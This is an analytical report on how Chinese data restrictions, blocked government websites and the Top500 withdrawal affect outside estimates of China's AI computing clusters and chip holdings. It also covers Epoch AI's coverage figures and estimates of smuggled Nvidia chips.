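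Chinese ministries, provinces, cities, universities and the army publish their own purchase notices. Commercial services collect them, but no single website holds them all. In April 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had restricted foreign access to databases including procurement documents, according to a summary by investingLive, a market news site.

In many cases, a collection seems to have closed while the original notices stayed online. The CSET, WireScreen and C4ADS studies described earlier used many purchase records, including some from 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows how many notices those researchers missed.

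Court judgments can show, for example, that a dealer failed to deliver Nvidia servers and the buyer sued. The official judgments database used to publish millions of rulings a year. The number fell by 63% between 2020 and 2022, according to *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024), a study for the Berlin think tank MERICS.

The loss of published judgments affects Chinese readers as much as foreign ones. Courts cite privacy as one reason for withholding judgments, but the relevant rules date from 2016, so they do not explain a fall in publication that began in 2021. Even at its best, the database was incomplete, with about 52% of cases online in 2017. Finding no lawsuit over a chip shipment is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

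Brussee found that the Supreme People's Court has also blocked foreign visitors from the Chinese version of its main website since September 2023. This does not show whether they can still open the judgments database.

### How many government websites refuse foreign visitors

In the best measurement so far, Brussee tried in November 2025 to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 places, including Shanghai as a baseline. Each site had three chances to respond within 15 seconds.

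| Result | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Opened from Shanghai | 91.3% |
| Opened from Hong Kong | 66.4% |
| Opened from Taiwan | 64.9% |
| Opened from the other 11 places | 46.7% to 49.7% |
| Timed out for visitors with US addresses | About 39% |
| Blocked visitors with US addresses | 8.3% |

Fewer than half of the sites opened in Europe, the United States or most of Asia, but deliberate blocking explains only a small part of the failures. Brussee counted a site as blocked if its server returned an explicit refusal, or if only computers inside China could look up its address. By this definition, 1,125 sites were blocked for American visitors. Some sites that timed out would probably have refused the visitor, so Brussee puts the total as high as 1,420, or 10.5%.

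Brussee thinks most time-outs come from poor connections. One request from the Netherlands reached China within seconds, then passed between routers in several cities without reaching its target, a provincial website in Shaanxi. The sites that timed out were mostly local and far from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where the main international links are. A planned blockade would more likely have started with central government websites.

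Politics may still explain why nobody repairs the connections. Officials inspect government websites every year and automatically fail any that leak state secrets or load slowly inside China, but they do not test access from abroad. A local official therefore risks nothing by neglecting foreign visitors and might avoid trouble by blocking them.

The blocking varies greatly by place, which also suggests that no national order is behind it. Anhui province has blocked foreign users consistently since October 2022. Jiangxi blocked them from its provincial sites in early 2025 and later restored access. A site in Zhejiang showed every foreign visitor outside Hong Kong a message that it had blocked their address over a suspected attack, even when the address had never connected to it before.

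For research on compute, the location of the blocked sites matters more than their number. Brussee found blocked sites among those of Inner Mongolia's government departments. Epoch AI dated a Huawei building in that region partly from a local government notice. If such a notice is blocked, researchers can still see the building in satellite images but can't tell from them when it opened for use.

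Brussee's figures cannot show how fast access is shrinking. In an earlier test for MERICS, Brussee and von Carnap could open 74% of 517 government websites from abroad and found explicit blocking on 3%. That test covered the most visited sites, which tend to have better servers, while the 2025 test included every county. The fall from 74% to under 50% could come entirely from the difference in which sites were tested.

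More websites may have closed since. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) reported in June that foreigners could no longer open the websites of the Central Party School and three ministries. One was the Ministry of Natural Resources, which handles land use and so might hold records of new data-centre sites. Li writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, and relies partly on activists. The report fits Brussee's findings but needs independent confirmation.

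### What analysts say they have lost

Jonah Victor, a former China analyst at the US Defense Department, interviewed specialists in government, universities, think tanks, news media and companies between January and May 2024. The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published the results in *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024). Most of the specialists were worried but not deterred, and often insisted that they could still get essential information by other routes. Many said the decline in travel and direct contact with Chinese colleagues was the worst disruption, worse than losing any database.

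Victor warns that such confidence is based on the restrictions so far and that more are likely. Part of the gloom also comes from comparing today's access with that of the 2000s and early 2010s, which analysts often recalled as the best years for open sources on China. Access in the 1960s was far worse than it is today.

Interviews like these are good at showing which sources people miss and how they replace them. They cannot measure the loss, partly because analysts cannot know what a closed database would have shown. Victor does not say how many people were interviewed, so "most" has no exact meaning, and the article does not claim to represent a consensus. The sample also probably leaves out people who gave up studying China because it had become too difficult. The passages on CNKI and Wind rest mainly on *Wall Street Journal* reports from 2023, so they do not independently confirm those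 reports.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published 88% of its top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022, according to a MERICS study by Brussee and von Carnap. Victor's article cites these figures but mistakenly attributes them to Chinese ministries. Brussee and von Carnap calculated the rates from the documents' serial numbers. For example, if numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10 are public and number 6 is not, the publication rate is 90%.

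The method is clever because it counts documents that nobody outside has seen. But the comparison starts from 2015, the most open year on record. The 2022 rate was the lowest since 2013, but it doesn't show what the missing documents were about.

MERICS collected the titles of science and innovation documents cited in other documents and checked how many were public. The public share began to fall after 2017. After 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology also stopped publishing the value of grants under a major national research programme. Those figures could have shown who received money for computing projects.

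Documents also disappear for mundane reasons. In 2023, Brussee and von Carnap checked 3,863 links from 2021 and found that 22% no longer worked. Most failed because the website had been redesigned or could not be reached. Only 2% of all the links failed because someone had removed the document from a working site.

### Did American think tanks provoke the closures?

According to the *Wall Street Journal*, *Silicon Twist* was among the American research that had helped to prompt the restrictions. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* mentions another CSET report, on Chinese programmes to recruit foreign talent, and work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

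CSET confirmed that it had used CNKI for the talent report but told Bloomberg that it did not know what had triggered the restrictions. CSET stated that it had received notice in March "like many other organizations and university libraries". Paul Scharre of CNAS largely accepted the newspaper's account and promised to continue the research (*Statement from CNAS Vice President Paul Scharre on Chinese Data Restriction*, 2023).

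The timing counts against the simplest version of the claim, that CSET's *Silicon Twist* prompted the restrictions. When the report came out in June 2022, the Data Security Law had been in force for nine months and the official company register already required a real-name login. That spring the State Council had warned that people could extract secrets by combining published government information. As early as 2018, an article on the state-secrets administration's website had discussed foreign open-source intelligence and named the investigative group Bellingcat.

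The data that closed also doesn't closely match what the think tanks had used. The first data known to have become unavailable on Wind was housing figures, and the data closed on CNKI included the population census. CSET lost access along with hundreds of universities that had never written about military chips. The think tanks' reports may well have hardened attitudes or sped up decisions, but the regulator had already built the system it used.

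The link between publication and closure is much stronger in Xinjiang than for CNKI. After foreign researchers used local population data as evidence of human rights abuses, at least three local governments took down their reports and later put them back without the sensitive parts, so only the data that had caused embarrassment stayed offline.

Victor suggests that the US government should obscure fragile public sources to protect them, much as it does with secret ones. Few China scholars want to change how they cite sources. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group told The China Project that somebody would eventually use any open data, so researchers should not hold back. Hiding a source may keep it online longer, but readers have to trust the analyst, and a chip count that nobody can check remains an estimate, however good the evidence. Epoch AI has faced this choice when deciding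 whether to name Chinese clusters.

CSET researchers argued in Time magazine in 2023 that secrecy would backfire on China, because analysts without data tend to assume the worst. They gave the example of aluminium tubes that Washington mistook for parts of an Iraqi nuclear programme before the 2003 war. American officials who don't know how many chips China has might likewise support stricter controls than the real number would justify. But secrecy about chips could also lead foreigners to underestimate China, which Beijing may prefer.

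### Brokers, borrowed logins and who bears the risk

US rules on trade with China have increased demand for the data that became harder to get. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* describes specialist firms that sell American companies the ownership and procurement records they need to avoid supplying blacklisted customers. One such firm, the Dutch company Datenna, opened an American subsidiary in 2023 and works mainly for US government clients.

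A broker's copy is convenient, but the customer often cannot compare it with the original, and it may be out of date. Old records are good enough for a state-owned telecoms company whose shareholders rarely change, but much less useful for a small dealer set up last year to import restricted chips.

Other routes differ mainly in who might face trouble in China.

- **A VPN with a Chinese address:** This involves no colleague in China. Most established services have no Chinese servers, and those designed for Chinese people abroad who want to watch films at home may be insecure.
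- **A connection through a private home:** Brussee used a commercial network of these for the tests. It makes a foreign request look like an ordinary local one, but it also puts a Chinese household's internet address in the website's records.
- **An online vendor:** Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer files from the blocked databases. The seller is in China and is supplying a foreigner.
- **A colleague or subsidiary in China:** Someone with a Chinese phone number logs in, downloads the record and sends it abroad. The database can link every search to that person.

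Passing on one company's published shareholder list is unlikely to lead to prosecution. The risk is greater if the company supplies the army, or if someone sends hundreds of records that together reveal a network of chip buyers. Officials could then accuse the sender of illegally providing material related to national security. Brussee and von Carnap think the revised Counter-Espionage Law is aimed at people who find ways around access restrictions, and that the risk may be unacceptable for due diligence in particular.

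## Whether counts of Chinese computing clusters have suffered

If the laws and closures since 2021 have hidden Chinese clusters from outsiders, foreign lists of those clusters should have become less complete. The nearest thing to a test of this is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues published in April 2025. They collected data on about 500 clusters worldwide from 2019 to early 2025. They concluded that Chinese owners may have grown more secretive, but this had not reduced coverage, the share of existing computing power that a dataset records.

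### How the researchers found clusters

Epoch AI's dataset includes a cluster only if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's largest AI cluster. By March 2025 a cluster needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents to qualify.

1. A program searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "A100 cluster" in successive 12-day periods from January 2019 to March 2025. It found more than 20,000 web pages.
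2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picked out the names and chip counts of any clusters on these pages. After merging duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 candidates.
3. They checked the candidates by hand and looked up each cluster's owner, location, chips and opening date.
4. They added clusters from technical papers on AI models and from existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers.

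The researchers' published search phrases are all in English, so the program would mostly find Chinese clusters that someone had described in English. Two analysts who read Chinese therefore searched separately for clusters in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the team also used published compilations of Chinese clusters. An Epoch employee rechecked most of the Chinese entries.

Even when the analysts found an announcement, they often could not tell how big the cluster was. Chinese announcements commonly leave out the type and number of chips. Some give one total for a computing zone with several campuses, or count server racks, which hold varying numbers of chips. For its separate database of AI models, Epoch AI also finds Chinese-language sources harder to search, though it thinks it misses few of the leading models.

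### How much Chinese computing power they recorded

To calculate coverage, Pilz and colleagues took a figure for China's total AI computing power from IDC, a market-research firm that measures performance in 16-bit exaflops. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, and "16-bit" is the length of the numbers in the calculation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so two totals are comparable only if both use the same length.

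At the end of 2023, the Chinese clusters in the dataset had a combined performance of 41.8 exaflops, or 10% of IDC's total of 417 exaflops for China.

| End of year | Chinese clusters in the dataset (exaflops) | IDC's total for China (exaflops) | Coverage | Share of the year's growth that the dataset captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% | – |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% | 10% |
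| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% | 15% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% | 5% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% | 34% |

Coverage stayed between 10% and 20% throughout, with no lasting decline. The last column, which is not in the study, divides each year's increase in recorded performance by the increase in IDC's total. Overall coverage includes old clusters, which can hide a year of poor coverage of new ones.

The dataset captured only about 5% of the growth in 2023, the year of the Mintz raid and the database closures and the first full year of the US chip controls. In 2024, when China's revised secrets law took effect, it captured 34%. Some clusters that opened in 2023 may be counted in 2024, because the researchers usually date a cluster by the first report of it. Over the two years together, the dataset captured 24% of the growth, more than in 2021 or 2022.

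The number of Chinese clusters the researchers added each year fell in 2021 and 2022 and rose again in 2024. The dip may reflect Chinese organisations building fewer, larger clusters rather than secrecy. The size a cluster needed to qualify kept rising, and China's share of the recorded performance grew until early 2022, when it reached about 40%, although the researchers are not sure that this growth was real.

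Pilz and colleagues describe their coverage of China and the United States as similar, but they measured the two differently. They found no reliable total like IDC's for any country other than China, so elsewhere they compared the chips in their dataset with press and analyst estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made and companies had bought.

By that measure, the dataset covers China much less completely than the United States. It contains about 17 to 21% of the chips that six large American companies held, though the figure ranges from 43% for Meta to zero for Apple and Amazon. It contains 8,000 of the about 540,000 chips that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent held together, or 1.5%.

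### Why Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market are almost absent

Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China, the A800, H800 and H20. The study's own counts suggest an even smaller share, with 2,000 A800s and H800s out of at least 200,000, and none of about a million H20s. The researchers found 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns, but left them out because they did not know whether the chips were on one site.

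There are two reasons why a count can capture 2% of the main legal imports and still record 20% of the country's computing power.

Researchers can record a cluster's performance without knowing its chips. If a city announces a computing centre of 1 exaflop and does not name the supplier, the dataset records the centre's performance but not its chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, such entries are especially common for China, and many of the unidentified chips are probably Chinese designs.

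The second is that the H20 is a weak chip. A million of them supply only about 140 exaflops, a fifth of IDC's total for 2024. The researchers could miss every H20 and still record much of the rest, which includes Chinese chips and Nvidia chips obtained before the US controls.

The H20 is better suited to running models than to training them, so its absence from the dataset matters less for estimates of training capacity. But it leaves the dataset with almost no information about which companies hold these chips.

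### What IDC's total may miss

The coverage figures are only as reliable as IDC's total. If Chinese owners hide a cluster of any size from both IDC and Epoch AI, the figures do not change.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025. If IDC's figure for 2024 left out a third of Chinese computing power, the true total would have been about 1,090 exaflops instead of 725, and the dataset's coverage would have been 13% instead of 20%. The 20% could also be too low, because IDC's total probably includes chips in clusters too small for the dataset.

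Other totals are of limited help. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* cites 788 exaflops for June 2025, from a Chinese industry conference, and an IDC forecast of 1,037 for the end of that year. The conference figure is reasonably close to IDC's, about a tenth below the midpoint between its numbers for 2024 and 2025, but both sources may depend on what Chinese owners and suppliers choose to report.

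Definitions of computing power also differ. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American think tank SCSP, reports that China's official goal for 2025 was only 105 exaflops of AI compute. IDC had already counted nearly seven times as much by the end of 2024, so the government was very probably using a different definition or numerical precision. Chinese announcements often omit the precision, and an analyst who mistakes a 32-bit figure for a 16-bit one underestimates a cluster by half or more.

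One check does not depend on IDC. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that China accounts for about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share at 72%. In March 2025, the cluster dataset put the Chinese share at 15% and the American share at about 75%. If Chinese owners had hidden far more than American ones, the Chinese share should have been smaller in the dataset than in the customs-based estimate, but it was larger.

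This only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion. The two estimates cover different periods, and the dataset includes older clusters from years when China's share was higher. Customs records can also miss smuggled chips.

### Announced clusters and hidden ones

Even a stable 10 to 20% may be unrepresentative. The researchers found mostly clusters that someone had chosen to publicise, and an owner with restricted chips or a military customer has good reason to keep quiet. The missing clusters could therefore differ from the recorded ones in the ways that matter to a foreign government.

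For each of the 25 largest known Chinese training runs, Pilz and colleagues also checked whether the dataset contained a cluster that could have done the work. It did for 16, or about two-thirds, compared with about half for the largest runs worldwide.

For eight of the 16 models, however, the researchers found a plausible cluster but no confirmation that the developer had used it. Six of those eight are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. For another four, they knew of the cluster only because the developer had described the training run. For the remaining four, two of them from DeepSeek, they learned of the cluster independently and listed it without reservation. The test also starts from models that developers have announced, so it cannot detect a secret training run on a secret cluster.

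Information about important clusters sometimes comes from leaks. DeepSeek is reportedly building a data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg estimated its size at about a gigawatt and expected part of it to open around the end of 2027. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the reports come from people familiar with the project, not from the company. Fear of the Counter-Espionage Law could make future sources less willing to talk.

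### Epoch AI's move to satellite images

The study's data end in early 2025, before Decrees 834 and 835, the yearly reports on important data and the blacklisting of TechInsights. Nobody has repeated the coverage calculation for the later period. Epoch AI last updated the cluster dataset in March 2026 and still offers it, but has marked it as deprecated.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the older dataset relied mainly on public disclosures and media reports, while its replacement uses satellite images and building permits to check capacity independently. The replacement started with 13 sites in the United States, and by late 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 sites.

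Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the new database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. To calculate this share, Epoch AI now divides by its own estimate of worldwide chip sales instead of using IDC's figures. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), that estimate draws on financial reports and analysts' estimates and includes Huawei.

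But the rise from 10–20% to 46% comes mostly from better information about American sites. Many American local governments post permits online that list a site's backup generators and their capacity, and Epoch AI says such documents are harder to get in other countries. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which displays Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among 86. Globaia attributes the small number to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

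Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025. Its analysts judged when each building started work partly from the coloured streaks that moving cooling fans leave in images of the site. They needed Chinese information for the rest of the estimate, including a published figure that about 76% of the area's server racks were in use.

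ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China, which would put between 4 and 5% of them in Horinger. Satellites also work best for finding very large sites, because a thousand chips in an ordinary office park have no cooling equipment that would stand out.

### China's withdrawal from the Top500

Chinese owners had begun to hide some of their best computers before most of the recent laws took effect. Since 1993 the Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, using results that owners submit voluntarily. Pilz and colleagues could use the list to estimate chip counts because an entry usually gives the total number of accelerator cores, which can be divided by the number of cores in one chip.

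In November 2019 China had 228 of the 500 places on the TOP500 list and the United States had 117, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025). By November 2025 China had 40, nearly all of them older machines that had not yet dropped off the list. A year later it had 18, while the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

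Chinese submissions to the Top500 ended in 2022 according to Pilz and colleagues, and in 2023 according to The Express Tribune (2026). The most powerful Chinese machines were missing from the list before then. Sunway OceanLight passed one exaflop in the Top500's 64-bit test by March 2021, Elektroniktidningen reports, but its operators never submitted it. Outsiders know its speed because the operators entered it in a prize competition, so they were evidently willing to tell other scientists about it.

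American sanctions are the most likely reason for Chinese secrecy about new supercomputers. In 2019 and 2021 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Chinese supercomputer makers and several national supercomputing centres over military uses. Pilz and colleagues note that announcements of new machines had often led to such sanctions, and an openly polemical article in Elektroniktidningen gives the same explanation. Neither cites a Chinese official or owner who confirms it. The dates are consistent with it, since OceanLight reached its speed half a year before the Data Security Law took effect.

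China returned to the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. It entered at No. 1 with 2.198 exaflops, more than 20% ahead of the next system, and was the first Chinese leader since 2017 (TOP500's *June 2026* (2026)). TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes it as previously unlisted. Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, collected the award in Hamburg (Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026)).

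Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, told The Express Tribune that he was surprised by the decision to submit the system but not by its speed. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that a cloud system from the state-owned operator China Telecom, with Chinese processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, joined the TOP500 list in November.

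Submissions resumed in 2026, when China's secrecy laws were stricter than when submissions had stopped, so the laws cannot have made it impossible to publish such details. Sanctions better explain the return. LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors, and its host had been on the US blacklist since 2021, so the host had little to lose from publicity.

The Top500 list was never a good measure of AI compute. LineShine has no AI accelerators, and the Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers, while AI models mostly use 16-bit or shorter ones. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the November edition had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, because new hardware is going to AI data centres that do not appear on the list. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune that LineShine would not make the top five if the big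 American cloud companies took part.

### Which cause explains the secrecy

Four causes could lead a Chinese owner to hide a cluster, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Clusters it should hide first | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| US blacklisting of supercomputer makers | Record-breaking state machines, from 2019 | Top machines missing from the Top500 by 2021, with a return in 2026 on Chinese chips |
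| US export controls on AI chips | Clusters with Nvidia chips, from October 2022 | Almost no A800s, H800s or H20s in the dataset |
| Commercial competition | Company clusters in every country | No Apple or Amazon chips in the dataset, and about 5% of Google's |
| Chinese secrecy and data laws | Clusters in China of any make, especially those of public bodies, from September 2021 | More new Chinese entries in 2024 than in 2021 and 2022 |

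Of the possible reasons for owners to disclose less about their clusters, Chinese law has the weakest support in this record, but the record is not well suited to detecting the law's effect. The laws may have made announcements vaguer without stopping them, which a count of clusters would not show. An owner can also have several reasons at once.

Chinese companies use AI chips in Malaysia as well as at home, so comparing what they disclose about similar clusters in the two countries could separate the effect of Chinese law from other causes of secrecy. US controls and commercial rivalry affect both, but Chinese data rules apply mainly to records inside China. If companies had become quieter only about their domestic clusters, the law would be a likely reason.

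Fear of US controls should make owners hide Nvidia chips but talk freely about Huawei's, whereas the Counter-Espionage Law does not distinguish between them. Meituan's openness about its domestic chips fits the explanation that owners fear US controls. But companies also have a reason to advertise domestic chips regardless of the law, because the Chinese government wants those chips to succeed.

A third comparison would be between city computing centres and private companies. The secrets law is strictest for public bodies, so its 2024 revision should have affected the cities first.

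### Why Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters

Epoch AI holds records that could support some of these comparisons, but outsiders cannot repeat the work from the public version. For clusters in mainland China and Hong Kong, it removes names and links and rounds every number to one significant figure. Pilz and colleagues also withheld their method for finding Chinese clusters and the compilations they used.

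Epoch AI and Pilz and colleagues withheld some of their data on Chinese clusters to protect their sources. Epoch AI refers to reports that American think-tank studies had made China less open, and worries that owners would remove information once they saw foreigners using it. Pilz and colleagues add, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had since lost content or carried malware. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data.

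The rounding alone makes individual entries unreliable. A cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000 and one of 16,000 as 20,000, so a difference of 14% looks like a doubling. These errors partly cancel out in a national total, but not in an estimate of whether one company could have trained a particular model.

The loss of names and links does more damage. Without them, readers cannot tell whether two entries describe the same cluster, whether the owner exaggerated, or whether the analysts misread a Chinese announcement. Outsiders also cannot reopen the links each year to see which pages have gone, as Brussee and von Carnap did with Chinese policy documents. Only Epoch AI and the researchers it trusts can do this check, which would directly measure whether sources on Chinese computing are disappearing.

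Epoch AI has been more open about Horinger, which it names, locates and shows in satellite images. Neither Huawei nor Chinese officials can withdraw those images, so naming the site carries less risk of losing evidence. Epoch AI also used the local government's notice about one of the buildings, but officials could withdraw that notice.

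## Estimating Chinese chip holdings and training runs from outside

Epoch AI's cluster dataset contains only the chips that somebody has found, at best about a fifth of the Chinese total. To estimate the rest, analysts start from sales. Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia reports its China revenue to American investors. Huawei's output is harder, and analysts use teardowns to work out which factories made its chips. Smuggled chips are the hardest, since almost everyone who handles them has a reason to keep quiet.

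Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and Chinese factories together supplied about 1.2 million more. Smuggling would then account for about a third of China's AI compute at the median, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

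### Diversion abroad and resale in China

Epoch AI separately estimates how many smuggled chips are diverted from the legal supply chain outside China and how many are resold to buyers inside the country. The two estimates should be about equal because they count the same chips.

The diversion estimate starts from twelve cases in US indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

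In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse several people who worked at Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. It also says that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most went to China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

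Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres found equipment equal to about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 may be in China, in a warehouse or in a data centre that nobody checked, so Epoch AI counts anywhere from none to all of them as being in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

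Almost none of this evidence depends on people in China, except the evidence of resale, which comes from reporters who contacted dealers there, read sales contracts and looked at photographs of the goods. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. A month later, *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and one dealer described an order for 2,000 of them.

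Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, a method it took from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Typical values of about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give some 120,000 chips. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports.

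CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave a stock level, those for servers offered about 1,200 chips on average and those for separate cards about 400. This implies a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers can advertise the same server, so some chips may be counted twice.

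Dealers advertise because they need customers and selling these chips is legal in China. But fewer reports in 2025 gave dealer counts, so Epoch AI widened its range for that year to 20 to 200 dealers. It does not explain why there were fewer reports. Dealers may have become more cautious, or editors may have lost interest in a story they had already covered.

Leaving out the Chinese evidence gives a rough measure of how much it contributes. The diversion estimate alone has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the resale estimate raises the median to 660,000 and the low end to 290,000 but leaves the high end unchanged. Epoch AI acknowledges that part of this narrowing is a statistical effect of averaging two uncertain estimates. If dealers in China stopped talking to reporters, analysts would lose a useful cross-check but keep most of what they know about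 the total.

### What share of the smuggling has come to light

Nobody knows how much smuggling has gone undetected, and this uncertainty matters more than any single case. The simplest way to allow for it is to divide the alleged total by an estimate of the share of smuggling that has become public.

| Share of smuggling that became public | Total, if all 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China |
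|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 350,000 |

Epoch AI's model also uses a median detection rate of about 25%, yet its median estimate for diversion is 530,000, less than half of the 1.1 million in the table, mainly because it discounts the allegations. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, as the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges imply, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are typically about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to about 150,000. Dividing that by the 25% detection rate gives roughly 610,000.

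The actual model is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total and repeats this many times. This produces many results rather than a single answer, and the median is the middle result.

Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on studies of other hidden crimes, which found that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than many other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is plausible for a company that keeps invoices, but the rate still rests partly on an analogy with other crimes. Epoch AI also gives two different upper limits for the rate, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. Using 60% instead of 80% raises the result of the simple calculation from 350,000 to 470,000.

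Chinese law is not the main reason for this gap, since smugglers hide mainly from American prosecutors and suppliers.

### How the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates compare

Two other public estimates cover the number of chips smuggled, one by CNAS for 2024 and one by ChinaTalk extending that work to 2025. The table gives the figures Epoch AI compiled for its comparison.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
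|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI counts about 23% more chips than the combined estimate but 47% more computing power, because it assumes smugglers brought in better chips. For 2024 it puts the share of H100s and H200s at about 83%, versus 67% for CNAS, with older A100s making up the rest. For 2025 it assumes about half were Blackwells, Nvidia's next generation, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times*' reporting on dealers support a large share of Blackwells.

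The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, all three would be wrong in the same direction. The most independent part is Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, which gives a median of 530,000 and an interval that includes the combined estimate.

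### Customs figures and purchase records

Customs statistics can provide evidence of smuggling without relying on dealers or prosecutors. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared China's statistics with Malaysia's. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of about $3 billion consistent with smuggling.

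An exporter who falsifies documents to get round American rules has little reason to deceive Chinese customs officers, who do not enforce those rules, so the Chinese government's figures may well be more accurate here. But gaps between the two sets of figures also have innocent causes. Customs agencies often record the country where goods were made, so a server that went from Malaysia to Singapore and then to China might appear in only one set. If the whole gap consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and some of those servers could be the same ones as in that case.

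Documents that name both a buyer and a chip usually cover small numbers of chips. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the total, since it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

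The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* reports that military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. The records of these requests do not show whether the chips arrived.

Records of winning bids are better evidence of sales. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared them with Nvidia's list of more than 120 partner firms in China and found that at least 23 had won contracts since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States has blacklisted for military ties, including a unit of the army. The contracts averaged about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000), and not all included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives its chips, and that China has more than enough domestic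 chips for military use.

Some buyers are not named in the official data, which The Wire China says generally indicates a sensitive state body. The Chinese authorities still publish these contracts but have clearly chosen to hide the buyer's identity.

### What DeepSeek says it used

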